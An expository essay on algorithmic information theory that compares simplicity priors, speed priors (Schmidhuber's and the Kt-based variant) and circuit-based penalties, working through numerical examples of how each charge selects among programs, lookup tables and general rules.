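# Speed and simplicity priors: how penalties on program length and running time choose among programs that do the same task

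## What does it mean to prefer one program over another that does the same task?

More than one program can usually perform the same task. For example, two routines can sort the same lists into the same order, even though one is short and slow and the other is long and fast. A learning system that searches for a program to fit its data will usually have a great many to choose from, and the data alone can't determine which of the fitting programs to choose. In the theory of inductive inference, that choice depends on a prior, which is a rule that gives every candidate program a weight before any data arrive. A simplicity prior gives a program of L bits a weight of about 2 to the power of minus L, so shorter programs get more weight. A speed prior also gives less weight to programs that require more computation. Ray Solomonoff, the founder of algorithmic information theory, published the basic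 idea of the simplicity prior in 1964, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the original speed prior in 2002.

Both rules penalize programs for being long or slow. People who rely on a program often also want it to consist of parts they have reason to trust. The program with the lowest penalty may not have such parts, and whether it does depends a good deal on how the penalty works.

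### Programs for a universal machine

Counting a program's bits requires a fixed language. Theorists use a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a finite table of rules and tapes of unlimited length. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) uses monotone Turing machines. A monotone machine reads its program from an input tape on which the head moves only forward, writes to an output tape that it can never revise, and uses further tapes for intermediate work. A universal machine can simulate every other machine. Its input begins with a code for some machine T, and it then processes the rest of the tape as T would, much like a computer running an interpreter. Theorists choose one universal machine U as the reference machine, and "a program of 60 bits" then means 60 bits on U.

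If every string of bits counted as a program, the weights would add up to infinity. There are 2^n strings of n bits, each with weight 2^−n, so the strings of each length have a total weight of 1, and there are infinitely many lengths. Requiring the programs to form a prefix-free code, a set of strings in which none is the beginning of another, keeps the total finite. The set {0, 10, 110, 111} is prefix-free, but adding 11 would change that because 110 begins with 11.

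For any prefix-free set of programs, the weights 2^−L sum to at most one. This is the Kraft inequality, and its proof uses an endless sequence of fair coin tosses, recorded as bits. The probability that the sequence begins with a particular program of L bits is 2^−L. No sequence can begin with two different programs from the set, because the shorter would then be a prefix of the longer. These events are therefore mutually exclusive, so their probabilities sum to at most one. In the small set above, the weights sum to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1, so no other program can be added if the set is to stay prefix-free.

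Conversely, any probability distribution Q yields a code in which an outcome x takes −log Q(x) bits, and that length is optimal to within one bit, as Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*. Saying that one program is ten bits longer than another is therefore equivalent to saying that its prior probability is 1,024 times lower.

On a monotone machine, the minimal programs for a string x form a prefix-free code. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, call p a minimal program for x if the machine has read exactly p when it writes the last bit of x. If more bits are added to the end of p, the machine still finishes x before reading them, so the longer string is not another minimal program for x.

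### Kolmogorov complexity and the Solomonoff prior

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that makes U print x. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, compares two sequences of 10,000 bits. One is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line loop can print. The other records the tosses of a fair coin. With overwhelming probability, the shortest program for the second sequence is about as long as the sequence, because the program has to contain it.

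Solomonoff's prior takes in every program for x and not just the shortest:

M(x) = the sum of 2^−|p| over all minimal programs p that print x

Here |p| is the length of p in bits, and a program "prints x" if its output begins with x. Equivalently, M(x) is the probability that U prints something beginning with x when its input tape holds random bits. Some tapes make U print x and then loop forever without printing anything more, so M(x0) + M(x1) can be less than M(x). A distribution that allows this shortfall is called a semimeasure.

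Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, derive the greater weight of short programs from indifference. They treat all strings of some large length, say 100 bits, as equally likely. A 60-bit program leaves 40 bits that it never reads, so 2^40 of these strings begin with it, while only 2^30 begin with a given 70-bit program. The shorter program therefore gets 1,024 times the weight, without any assumption that simpler programs are more likely. Rathmanner and Hutter regard this as a fundamental justification of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Their claim may be too strong, because the indifference is over the input strings of one particular machine, and the choice of machine affects which programs are short.

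Neither quantity is computable. To find K(x), one would have to run all the shorter programs and see which of them print x, but some never stop, and no general method can distinguish these from programs that are merely slow. M(x) can be approximated from below by running all programs side by side for longer and longer, and adding 2^−|p| whenever a program p completes x. The running total converges to M(x), but one never learns how far it still has to go. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, accordingly classify M as computable from below but not computable outright. The conditional probability of the next symbol, which a forecaster needs, is harder to compute. A computation can converge on it, but neither steadily from below nor steadily from above. In practice, one has to use a restricted language or a limited search, and results about the ideal prior do not automatically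 carry over.

### Why evidence cannot separate programs that agree

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, has a convenient form for two rivals. The odds after seeing the data equal the odds before, multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities that the two hypotheses gave to the data. Let program A have 60 bits and program B 70, and let both print exactly what the world has produced so far. Each gave the data probability 1. The ratio is 1, and the odds stay where the prior put them:

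2^−60 : 2^−70 = 1,024 : 1

The odds are 1,024 to 1 after a hundred observations and remain so after a billion. The same is true of programs that output probabilities instead of definite predictions, provided that both programs gave the same probability to everything observed.

As the data rule out competing programs, the shares of A and B rise in proportion. If only these two survive, A holds about 99.9 per cent of the total and B about 0.1. However, using a simplicity prior is not the same as picking the shortest program. Suppose that 1,024 different programs of 70 bits all agree with B about the next observation. Together they weigh as much as A. The sum M includes their combined weight, which a rule that keeps only the shortest program ignores.

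How much the choice between two programs matters depends on how far their outputs agree. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) considers a string that begins with ten zeros. One program prints zeros forever, and another prints ten zeros and then ones. Both fit the first ten bits but predict different eleventh bits. The philosopher Nelson Goodman had posed the same puzzle with emeralds. He called a thing "grue" if it is green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald anyone has seen then supports "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green". In such a case the prior alone determines the forecast, and Neth stresses that a reference machine with odd enough primitives would favour the program that switches to ones. The prior stops deciding between the two programs when the eleventh bit arrives, because one of them is then wrong and its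 weight drops to zero, however large it was.

Some pairs of programs, such as two correct sorting routines, agree on every possible input. The choice between them doesn't matter to someone who only wants forecasts, but it does matter to someone who plans to read the program, alter it or reuse part of it. The prior still favors the shorter program by 1,024 to 1. In most practical cases, which lie somewhere between the zeros and the sorting routines, two programs pass every test anyone has run but may differ on untried inputs.

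### When the fit is imperfect

Real data contain noise and real programs make mistakes, so a rule that demands exact agreement is too strict. The minimum description length principle, or MDL, relaxes it. In its simplest version, which Grünwald calls crude, one describes the data in two parts and picks the hypothesis H that makes the sum smallest:

L(H) + L(D|H)

L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down the hypothesis H, and L(D|H) is the number needed to write down the data D given H, which in effect means the bits that correct H's errors. Grünwald uses curve fitting as an example. Some polynomial of degree n − 1 passes through any n points with different x-values, so L(D|H) is negligible, but its coefficients take many bits and it tends to fit new points from the same source badly. A straight line takes few bits but leaves large errors to correct. A curve between these two in complexity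 usually gives the smallest sum of L(H) and L(D|H).

Suppose program A is 60 bits long, program B is 70 bits long, and the task is to answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions. B answers all of them correctly, while A gets some wrong. A correction consists of the number of errors, which takes the same space for both programs and can be ignored here, and a list of which answers to flip. If A makes one error, there are 1,000 possible lists, so specifying the right one takes just under 10 bits. This brings A's total to almost exactly 70 bits, so its shorter length makes up for the one error. If A makes two errors, there are 499,500 possible lists, and specifying the right one takes about 19 bits. A's total is then about 79 bits, and the odds are nearly 500 to 1 against it, compared with 1,024 to 1 in its favour on length alone.

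When a hypothesis assigns probabilities, L(D|H) is −log P(D|H), so minimizing L(H) + L(D|H) selects the hypothesis with the largest product of prior weight and probability of the data, which is also the one Bayes' rule makes most probable. Grünwald points out that the same hypothesis can be long under one code and short under another, so the procedure is arbitrary until someone justifies the code used for L(H). If the hypothesis has numerical parameters, one must also decide how many digits to write down, and theory gives some guidance here. Troiani and Murfet prove that, for a broad class of computable statistical models, −log M of n independent observations is at most the misfit of the best parameter setting plus a term that grows as λ log n, up to smaller corrections. In well-behaved models λ is half the number of parameters, so at 1,000 observations each parameter adds about five bits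 to the bound. Yang and colleagues note that researchers still dispute whether reasoning in the style of Occam's razor applies to large neural networks.

### Circuits as a second way to describe a computation

A computation can also be written as a Boolean circuit instead of a program. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes one or two bits and outputs one. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and, in some conventions, XOR, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. Wires carry bits from the inputs through the gates to the output and never loop back. Circuit size is the number of gates, and circuit depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output.

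Two different circuits can check whether a string of eight bits contains an odd number of ones, giving the same answer on all 256 inputs. The first uses seven XOR gates in a chain. It combines the first two bits, then the result with the third bit, and so on, for a depth of seven. The second combines the bits in pairs, then combines those results in pairs, then combines the two that remain. It also uses seven gates, but has a depth of three. A penalty on depth therefore favors the second circuit, although the two tie under a penalty on size.

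Circuits differ from programs in ways that affect these penalties. A program can contain a loop, so a few dozen bits may describe a computation that runs for a million steps. In a circuit, each gate operates once per evaluation, so size measures both how much there is to write down and how much work gets done. Depth corresponds to elapsed time if every gate operates as soon as its inputs are ready. A plain circuit also has no subroutines. A gate's output can feed any number of other gates, but applying the same operation to new inputs requires a second copy of the gates that perform it, whereas a program could call the same code again. Finally, a circuit handles inputs of only one fixed length, while one program can handle every length.

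### Trusted components

A trusted component is a part of a program whose behaviour people have reason, independent of the prior, to rely on. The reason might be a mathematical proof that a sorting routine always sorts, years of use without a failure, or a reading of the code by someone competent. Such reasons apply to the part only in a particular role, so a proof about sorting lists of whole numbers gives no assurance about a program that gives the routine other input or mishandles its output.

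Suppose that program B is 70 bits long and contains a routine that has been proven correct, that program A uses 60 bits of improvised code, and that both have sorted every list so far correctly. The simplicity prior gives a program of length L a weight of 2^−L, so it favors A by 1,024 to 1. The proof doesn't change these odds, because it doesn't make the routine shorter. A speed prior also penalizes computation, but the amount of computation doesn't measure how far a program can be trusted any more than length does. The evidence doesn't help either, since A and B agree on all of it. The proof could affect the odds if someone found a list on which A fails and added it to the record with the right answer. Changing the penalties could also affect them, for instance by making the routine a primitive of the language, so that a program can call it without containing it.

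Shorter programs are probably often easier to trust, since short code is easier to read and to prove things about. But a simplicity prior depends only on length, so it gives two 60-bit programs the same weight even if one is backed by a proof and nobody has ever examined the other.

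## How is running time charged, and what does each charge select?

A simplicity prior gives two programs of equal length the same weight, even if one finishes in a millisecond and the other runs for a century. Schmidhuber objected in *The Speed Prior* (2002) that Solomonoff's prior M therefore gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. Penalizing slow programs requires a rule that converts running time into bits, and there are several such rules, which favour different programs. Schmidhuber's rule can favour a short, slow program over a longer, faster one even more strongly than Solomonoff's prior does.

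### Kt cost and the FAST search

The best-known conversion comes from the computer scientist Leonid Levin. If a program p takes t steps on the reference machine to print a string x, then

Kt cost = |p| + log t

with the logarithm to base 2. A program that runs for a million steps pays about 20 bits for its time, and one that runs for a billion pays about 30. The exchange rate is one bit per doubling of the running time.

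This rate matches the running time of a blind search. There are 2^L strings of L bits, so trying each for t steps takes 2^L × t = 2^(L + log t) steps. The search takes twice as long if the target program is one bit longer or twice as slow.

Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* describes a procedure called FAST that runs all programs in phases. Phase i gives 2^(i − |p|) steps to every program p of at most i bits. In phase 10, for example, a 4-bit program gets 64 steps and a 9-bit program gets two. A program that needs t steps to produce x finishes in phase i exactly when t ≤ 2^(i − |p|), that is, when its Kt value, |p| + log₂ t, is at most i. Each phase restarts every program, but this wastes little time because the earlier phases together take less time than the current one.

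FAST prints every string as quickly as that string's fastest program would, up to a constant factor. The factor is around 2^|p|, where |p| is the program's length in bits, so for a 200-bit program it is about 10^60. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, also describes Levin search, which divides time similarly to solve problems. Levin search gives each program a share of the total time in proportion to its prior probability, and doubles the total until some program's output passes a test. Schmidhuber concedes that the same huge constant applies.

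### Schmidhuber's prior charges for length twice

Schmidhuber based the speed prior on a postulate. The total prior probability of everything that the most efficient method cannot compute within time t should be inversely proportional to t. Since each phase of FAST takes roughly twice as long as the one before, he gives phase i a weight of 2^−i:

S(x) = the sum over all phases i of 2^−i × S_i(x)

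Here S_i(x) is the sum of 2^−|p| over the programs that finish x in phase i.

Filan and colleagues worked out how much a single program contributes to this sum. Suppose that p first finishes x in phase i. It contributes 2^−i × 2^−|p| in that phase. It also finishes in every later phase, where it contributes half as much each time, so its total is 2 × 2^−i × 2^−|p|. The phase number i is the Kt cost rounded up to a whole number, which means that 2^−i lies between half of 2^−|p|/t and the whole of it. The program's total contribution therefore lies between 2^−2|p|/t and twice that amount. Adding up the programs gives

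S(x) = the sum of 2^−2|p|/t over the programs that print x, up to a constant factor

A program's length |p| reduces its contribution in two ways. A longer program gets fewer steps in each phase, so it tends to finish in a later phase, which has less weight. The factor 2^−|p| in S_i(x) also lowers its contribution.

A sampling procedure that Schmidhuber calls GUESS leads to the same formula. GUESS tosses a coin until it lands heads and, if this takes i tosses, sets a budget of 2^i steps and starts the machine. Whenever the machine needs another bit of its program, GUESS tosses the coin to choose it and halves the budget. For p to run to completion, these tosses must produce the bits of p, which has probability 2^−|p|. The budget must also still allow t steps after |p| halvings, which has probability about 2^−|p|/t. Multiplying the two gives 2^−2|p|/t.

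Filan and colleagues propose a variant that charges for length once:

S_Kt(x) = the sum of 2^−|p|/t over the minimal programs p that print x

S_Kt gives each program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its Kt value. Doubling the running time lowers a program's weight as much as one extra bit of description does under S_Kt, and as much as half a bit does under Schmidhuber's prior.

### What the theorems cover

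Under S_Kt, the strings that no program can compute within t steps have a total weight of at most 1/t. The proof uses the shortest such strings, meaning those whose shorter prefixes can all be computed within t steps. Every program p for one of these strings takes more than t steps, so its weight is less than 2^−|p|/t. None of these strings is a prefix of another, so on a monotone machine none of their programs is a prefix of another either. By the Kraft inequality, the terms 2^−|p| then sum to at most one, which gives the bound of 1/t.

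In the long run, fast programs also outweigh slow ones. Suppose some program prints the first n symbols of a sequence in f(n) steps, and g(n) grows faster than f(n). As n increases, the share of S_Kt from programs that need more than g(n) steps shrinks to zero. This can take a very long time, because a slow program that is 30 bits shorter than a fast one contributes more to S_Kt until the fast one is 2^30 times as fast.

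The main theorem of Filan and colleagues concerns prediction. A predictor based on S_Kt forecasts each symbol of a sequence before seeing it and incurs a loss between 0 and 1. Its competitor knows μ, the probability distribution that generates the data. If the competitor has an expected loss of L over n symbols, the S_Kt predictor's expected loss exceeds L by at most

2D_n + 2√(L × D_n), with D_n = O(log n)

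where O(log n) means at most a constant times log n. The theorem applies if μ is estimable in polynomial time. This means that some program can calculate the probability of a string, up to a constant factor, in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the string's length. If the data are deterministic and correct forecasts cost nothing, L is zero and the S_Kt predictor makes at most logarithmically many mistakes. In the worst case L grows in proportion to n, and the excess is of order √(n log n), which is still negligible per symbol.

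The proof constructs a decoder that produces x from about −log μ(x) bits in polynomial time. S_Kt therefore gives x a weight of at least μ(x) divided by a polynomial, so the bound on D_n is of order log n. For Schmidhuber's prior, the same argument only guarantees μ(x)² divided by a polynomial, because length counts twice. The bound on D_n then includes the entropy of the data, which grows by one bit per toss for a fair coin, so the guarantee becomes worthless. For deterministic data, μ(x) is 1 and squaring it changes nothing, so Schmidhuber's prior also makes at most logarithmically many mistakes on sequences that some program prints in polynomial time.

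How well it predicts random data remains an open question, though Filan and colleagues suspect that no comparable bound holds. A rough calculation suggests what might go wrong. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, squaring the probabilities turns odds of 9 to 1 into odds of 81 to 1. A predictor that has to state a probability would then be overconfident, although one that only has to name the likelier side would lose nothing.

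The double charge makes Schmidhuber's prior easier to compute. After k phases of FAST, the remaining phases can add at most 2^−k to it. For S_Kt the bound is weaker, 2/(k + 1), because so many long programs run briefly. As a result, Filan and colleagues can approximate Schmidhuber's prior to any fixed relative accuracy in time exponential in the length of x, while their method for S_Kt takes doubly exponential time.

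They also prove that neither prior has such an approximation in polynomial time. If one existed, it could be used to generate a sequence in which each symbol is the one the approximation rates as less likely. That sequence would take only polynomial time to compute, so a predictor using the approximation should make few mistakes on it, but the predictor would be wrong every time. On any sequence that a program can print in polynomial time, approximating Schmidhuber's prior takes polynomial time, while approximating S_Kt takes exponential time. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) uses only a finite version of Schmidhuber's prior, with programs of a fixed length, which is not guaranteed to converge to the full prior.

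### Three programs for one task

Suppose three programs give the same answers on some task. Program A is 200 bits long and takes 2^30 steps, about a billion. Program B is 230 bits long and takes 2^12 steps, or 4,096. It is fast because it relies on a trusted component. Program C is a lookup table of stored answers that is 5,000 bits long and takes 2^5 steps, or 32. The table below gives the charge for each program in bits.

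| Prior | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's, \|p\| | 200 | 230 | 5,000 |
| S_Kt, \|p\| + log t | 230 | 242 | 5,005 |
| Schmidhuber's, 2\|p\| + log t | 430 | 472 | 10,005 |

All three priors give A more weight than B, by a factor of 2^30 under Solomonoff's prior, 2^12 under S_Kt and 2^42 under Schmidhuber's prior. B's speed reduces its penalty by 18 bits under either speed prior, but its extra length adds 30 bits under S_Kt and 60 under Schmidhuber's. Schmidhuber's original speed prior therefore favors the slower program more strongly than Solomonoff's prior does, even though Solomonoff's ignores running time.

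Under a logarithmic charge, a fast program's speed can make up for only a little extra length. A's billion steps add just 30 bits to its charge under S_Kt, so a program more than 30 bits longer than A ranks below it even if it finishes in a single step. Under Schmidhuber's prior, the limit is 15 bits. B could still rank above A on longer data if A's running time grows faster than B's. If A's time grows with the square of the data's length and B's grows in proportion to the length, the two rank equally once the data are 4,096 times as long under S_Kt, or about four trillion times as long under Schmidhuber's prior.

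A linear charge adds r bits for every step, for a total of |p| + r × t bits. A and B have equal totals when r is 30/(2^30 − 2^12), or about 2.8 × 10^−8, and B and C have equal totals when r is 4,770/(2^12 − 2^5), or about 1.17. The charge selects A at rates below the first value, B between the two, and C above the second. C, the table, can be selected here because every step adds the same number of bits. Under a logarithmic charge, each step adds fewer bits than the one before. At the end of each program's run, one more step adds about 0.00035 bits for B and about a billionth of a bit for A.

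The program with the trusted component is therefore selected over a range of rates spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. But the definition of a linear charge doesn't specify a rate, and another task would have a different range. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger considers this a general weakness of speed priors. An argument that some balance between speed and simplicity would select the right program is of little use if we don't know how to find that balance.

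The result for C also depends on what counts as a step. A machine that reads its program bit by bit from a tape needs at least 5,000 steps to read 5,000 bits. On such a machine, C would be both longer and slower than B, so it would lose to B at every rate. C can beat B only on a machine that already holds the program in memory and can jump straight to the right entry.

### Hard limits on running time

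A hard limit adds no penalty for running time up to T steps and excludes any program that takes longer, so it selects the shortest program that remains. In the example, this is A if T is at least 2^30, B if T is at least 2^12 but less than 2^30, and C if T is at least 32 but less than 2^12.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, study how the length of the shortest program for a string x changes as the time limit rises. With a tight limit, it is about the length of x, because the quickest program contains x and prints it. With a looser limit it drops, sometimes abruptly, until it reaches the Kolmogorov complexity K(x). If A, B and C are the only candidates, the length drops from 5,000 to 230 bits at 2^12 steps and to 200 at 2^30. Any rule that penalizes both length and running time picks either the program that prints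 x directly or one that produces a drop, since every other program is at least as long and at least as slow as one of these. The rules differ only in which of these programs they pick.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, set a hard limit on the running time of models that assign probabilities to data. Among the models that run within the limit, they select the one with the smallest sum of program length and expected bits needed to encode the data, as in the MDL principle. They call the length of the selected program the epiplexity of the data, and use it to measure how much structure an observer with limited computation can learn. The expected bits needed to encode the data with that program are the time-bounded entropy.

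A model must be able to generate samples and calculate the probability of any string it receives, both within the time limit. The second requirement matters for pseudorandom generators, which are fast programs that stretch a short random seed into a long string that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. Cryptographers believe that such generators exist but have not proved it.

Suppose a pseudorandom generator stretches a 256-bit seed to a million bits. The output has low Kt complexity, because a short program can contain the generator and the seed and print the whole string quickly. A model that receives only the output would take too long to recover the seed, so it can do little better than treat the string as a million coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues prove that for polynomial-time models, the time-bounded entropy of such data is nearly the maximum and the epiplexity is nearly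 constant. Limiting the time to produce data can therefore give a very different estimate of how simple the data are than limiting the time to assign them a probability.

A program can also carry its own time limit. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) describes how to do this for programs that keep refining their predictions for as long as they run. Extra bits encode the limit, and wrapper code stops the program at that point and uses its latest estimates. A round number such as 2^30 takes few bits to write, so a simplicity prior penalizes the limit only slightly, but it doesn't favor programs for having one.

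### Worst-case and average time

Most useful programs handle many inputs and take longer on some than on others. Hubinger distinguishes priors that charge for the largest number of steps on any input from priors that charge for the average over some distribution of inputs. Consider two programs of equal length that handle 1,000 equally likely inputs. The first takes ten steps on 999 of them and a million on the other, for an average of about 1,010. The second always takes 5,000 steps. Charging for average time favors the first program, while charging for worst-case time favors the second by a factor of 200.

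If the hard inputs become ten times as common, the first program's average rises to about 10,000 steps, and the second program is faster on both measures. A charge on average time therefore depends on the mix of inputs in the training data, and being very slow on rare inputs may add little to a program's charge. A charge on worst-case time avoids this, but a single input can then determine which program is selected, and if inputs can be of any length, the number of steps may have no maximum.

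### Circuit size and circuit depth

In a circuit, every gate operates on every input, so the worst-case and average running times are the same. Hubinger calls penalties on circuit size and depth speed priors, although a commenter on his essay found this use of the term nonstandard. He argues that circuit size has an advantage over a Turing machine's running time because it gives weights with a finite total by itself, since the number of gates is already a kind of description length. Running time alone doesn't give a finite total, because infinitely many programs can finish in the same number of steps if they differ only in code they never run. One has to add a penalty on description length and balance the two.

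The claim about time is right for machines that hold the program in memory. But a tape machine takes at least one step to read each bit, so 2^−t is at most 2^−|p|. The weights under a penalty of one bit per step therefore have a finite sum over any prefix-free set of programs.

The claim about circuits fails if every circuit with s gates gets a weight of 2^−s. A description of a circuit must specify where each gate gets its inputs, which takes about log s bits per gate when there are s gates to choose from. The number of circuits with s gates therefore grows roughly as 2^(s log s), which is faster than 2^s, so the total weight is infinite. Penalizing each gate by ten bits, or any other fixed number, doesn't help, because log s eventually exceeds that number.

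The claim holds if the weights go to functions instead of circuits. There are 2^(2^n) Boolean functions of n input bits, so the total is finite if each gets the weight of its smallest circuit. But this is a poor prior, because functions with large circuits and no discernible pattern are so numerous that they get nearly all the weight. For n = 8, there are 2^256 functions. Each needs at most 203 gates, since 14 gates can compute every function of the first two bits that needs a gate, and 63 switches of three gates each can select the right result according to the other six bits. The weights therefore add up to at least 2^256 × 2^−203 = 2^53. The function that checks for an odd number of ones needs seven gates, so its share of the total is at most 2^−60.

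Anyone who only wants the smallest circuit that fits the data can ignore this problem, because it doesn't change how individual circuits rank. A proper prior has to penalize the wiring as well, which makes Hubinger's remark that size is a kind of description length accurate.

Circuit depth behaves differently because it ignores how many gates work in parallel. A commenter in the same discussion observed that a lookup table with N entries needs a depth of only about log N, although a rule that copies one input bit needs even less. The commenter suggested charging for wire length. Very large tables would then be slow, because a table with N entries fills a volume proportional to N in three-dimensional space, and a signal has to travel a distance of about the cube root of N.

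### Is the world cheap to compute?

Whether penalizing running time improves predictions depends on where the data come from. Schmidhuber assumes that a computer produced the history of the universe, and argues that its resources would be limited, which would make histories that need little computation more probable than those that need a lot. In an account published by Serious Science, he adds that there is no physical evidence against a finite program computing that entire history.

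Schmidhuber draws several predictions from the speed prior. The probability that the universe will last 2^n times longer than it already has is at most about 2^−n. Events that look random, such as the decay of a neutron, follow the output of a fast pseudorandom generator that nobody has discovered yet. Large-scale quantum computers will not work well, because they would require too much computation. He admits that although the prediction about randomness might be confirmed one day, failing to find the generator within any fixed period wouldn't refute it.

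Hubinger points to quantum mechanics as evidence against a speed prior. The central formula of the standard model of particle physics fits on a page, yet simulating quantum systems takes a great deal of computation. Physicists know many approximations that give almost the same results much faster, but there is no sign that nature works that way.

Suppose the exact theory simulates 300 two-state particles in the obvious way, by keeping track of 2^300 numbers, which adds at least 300 bits to its Kt. Suppose also that an approximate theory is 200 bits longer but takes only 2^40 steps. Solomonoff's prior gives the exact theory 2^200 times the weight of the approximation, whereas S_Kt gives the approximation at least 2^60 times the weight of the exact theory. Experiments could overturn the S_Kt ranking. Each time the exact theory correctly predicts with certainty a result to which the approximation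 gives a probability of one half, the odds for the exact theory double, so sixty such results would cancel a lead of 2^60. Where the two theories make the same predictions, the prior decides between them. The loss theorem for S_Kt is not known to apply here, because it requires probabilities that can be estimated in polynomial time, and nobody knows how to do this for quantum systems in general on an ordinary computer.

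Hubinger seems to have the better argument on fundamental physics, since quantum mechanics has passed its tests and the hidden generator is still hypothetical. But most learning systems deal with data from a much higher level, where he thinks a speed prior could do well. Evolution has favoured organisms that use little energy, which often means doing little computation. The human brain, for instance, has a lot of memory but is slow at sequential computation, so much of what people do may come from procedures that take few steps.

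## When does a charge on time select a lookup table instead of a general rule?

Looking up a stored answer usually takes fewer steps than computing it, so a strong enough penalty on running time favours programs that store answers. A lookup table contains answers only for the inputs stored in it, and its output for any other input is no better than a guess.

Unrolling a loop is a milder version of the same thing. A loop keeps one copy of its instructions and spends a few steps on each pass counting and deciding whether to repeat. An unrolled program contains a copy of the instructions for every pass, so it doesn't need to count. Suppose every training input needs 16 passes, the instructions for one pass take 40 bits and ten steps, and the loop's control code adds 30 bits in total and four steps per pass. The loop then takes 70 bits and 224 steps, while the unrolled program takes 640 bits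 and 160 steps. A linear charge above about 8.9 bits per step selects the unrolled program, which fails on any input that needs more than 16 passes.

Stored answers are harmless if they cover every case. *Memory access is O(N^[1/3])* (2025) describes N-step cryptographic procedures in which each step either mixes in a value or leaves it out, depending on one bit of the input. Storing the combined result for all 256 patterns of eight bits reduces the work to N/8 steps, and the program still gives the right answer on every input. A charge on time does not favor programs that cover cases outside the data.

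### The crossover

Take a yes-or-no task with 20-bit inputs, of which there are about a million. A lookup table for m cases stores 20 bits of input and one bit of answer for each, or 21m bits, and needs about 32 steps to find an entry. The general rule takes 230 bits and 4,096 steps. If the prior charges 0.1 bit per step, and charges it once, on the average run, the totals are

table: 21m + 3.2

rule: 230 + 409.6 = 639.6

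At 30 cases, the table's total is 633.2 bits, slightly lower than the rule's. At 31 cases, the table's total is 654.2 bits, and the rule's is lower. Each further case adds 21 bits to the table's total and nothing to the rule's.

The result is very different if the prior adds up the time over all m cases:

table: 21m + 3.2m = 24.2m

rule: 230 + 409.6m

Now the table wins at every m, and its lead grows by about 385 bits with each new case. The programs, data and exchange rate haven't changed, so whether more data helps the rule or the table depends here on how running time is charged. That convention is easy to leave unstated when saying that a prior "penalizes running time".

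A summed charge can still select the rule if the exchange rate is low enough. At r bits per step, each new case adds 21 + 32r bits to the lookup table's total penalty and 4,096r bits to the rule's. These are equal when r is 21/4,064, or about 0.0052. Below that rate, the rule eventually has the lower penalty, though this may take many cases. The table below gives the smallest number of cases at which it does.

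| Charge on time | Average run, charged once | Summed over all cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 11 |
| 0.001 bit per step | 12 | 14 |
| 0.005 bit per step | 12 | 339 |
| 0.1 bit per step | 31 | never |
| 1 bit per step | 205 | never |
| Logarithm of the time | 12 | 12 |

The convention makes no difference in the last row because m cases take m times as long as one, which adds log m to both programs' charges. Schmidhuber's prior and S_Kt both use the total time a program takes to print the whole string, so they sum over the data, but they charge for the logarithm of that time, so the summing doesn't affect the choice between the two programs.

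Filan and colleagues give a more general reason to avoid a summed linear charge. Their guarantee for S_Kt requires the prior to lower the true distribution's weight by no more than a polynomial factor. A guarantee that allowed an exponential factor would be empty, because a predictor that treats every bit as a fair coin toss would satisfy it without learning anything. That predictor gives each string of n bits a probability of 2^−n, which is never lower than the true probability by more than a factor of 2^n. A summed charge of 409.6 bits per case shrinks the rule's weight exponentially, so this kind of proof gives no useful guarantee for the rule.

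### What a table really costs

The figure of 21 bits per case favors the rule, because a table can be stored in less space. *When Cycles Are Cheap, Some Tables Can Be Huge*, a paper on data structures, points out that some applications can tolerate wrong answers for inputs that are not in the table. Its method therefore drops the stored inputs and searches by brute force for a compact mapping that gives the right outputs. In preliminary tests, this used about a tenth of the memory of traditional hash tables, with competitive or better lookup speed. Such errors also go unpenalized when programs are judged only on the training cases. At 2.1 bits per case and the same 32 steps, the crossover under the average-run charge moves from 31 cases to 304.

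The figure of 32 steps also depends on the type of machine. In an MIT lecture on models of computer memory, Demaine describes the standard random-access model as one in which a program can reach any memory location in the same amount of time. On a tape machine that has to scan all 21m bits for every lookup, the rule scores better than the table at 186 cases or more, even when the running time is summed and charged at 0.1 bit per step.

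### Colliding spheres

A fast program can fail on new inputs even if it stores no answers. Hubinger's example is a model of perfect spheres bouncing in a cube. During training, most spheres collide only with close neighbours. A simplicity prior should select a program that checks every pair, because singling out the local pairs makes the program longer. A speed prior favours checking only the local pairs, which is much faster and works until the spheres mix.

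An invented example shows how much depends on the charge. 100 spheres form 4,950 pairs, but if each sphere only ever meets six neighbours, checking 300 pairs is enough. At ten steps per check and 0.1 bit per step, this shortcut saves 4,650 bits on a run that simulates one moment of motion. Listing the 300 pairs adds about 3,680 bits to the program, so the shortcut lowers the total penalty by about 970 bits. Under a logarithmic charge, it would save only four bits of time penalty, far less than the list adds.

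Games and physics simulations often use a method between these two. The program divides the cube into cells, keeps track of which spheres are in each, and checks only spheres in the same or adjoining cells. This method remains correct after the spheres mix. It is fast, though slower than a fixed list, and takes more code than checking every pair, so a mixed prior could select it at an intermediate exchange rate. A charge on time can therefore favor a faster program that is still general, although a strong enough charge will still select the fixed list.

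Hubinger argues that sufficiently diverse training data would fix much of the problem in his own example. A prior on circuit size should already handle collisions at new positions within a local region, and if the data include plenty of mixing, it should learn the whole problem. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* (2022) adds that ordinary neural network training already has some preference for simplicity, so adding a speed penalty might not harm generalisation much.

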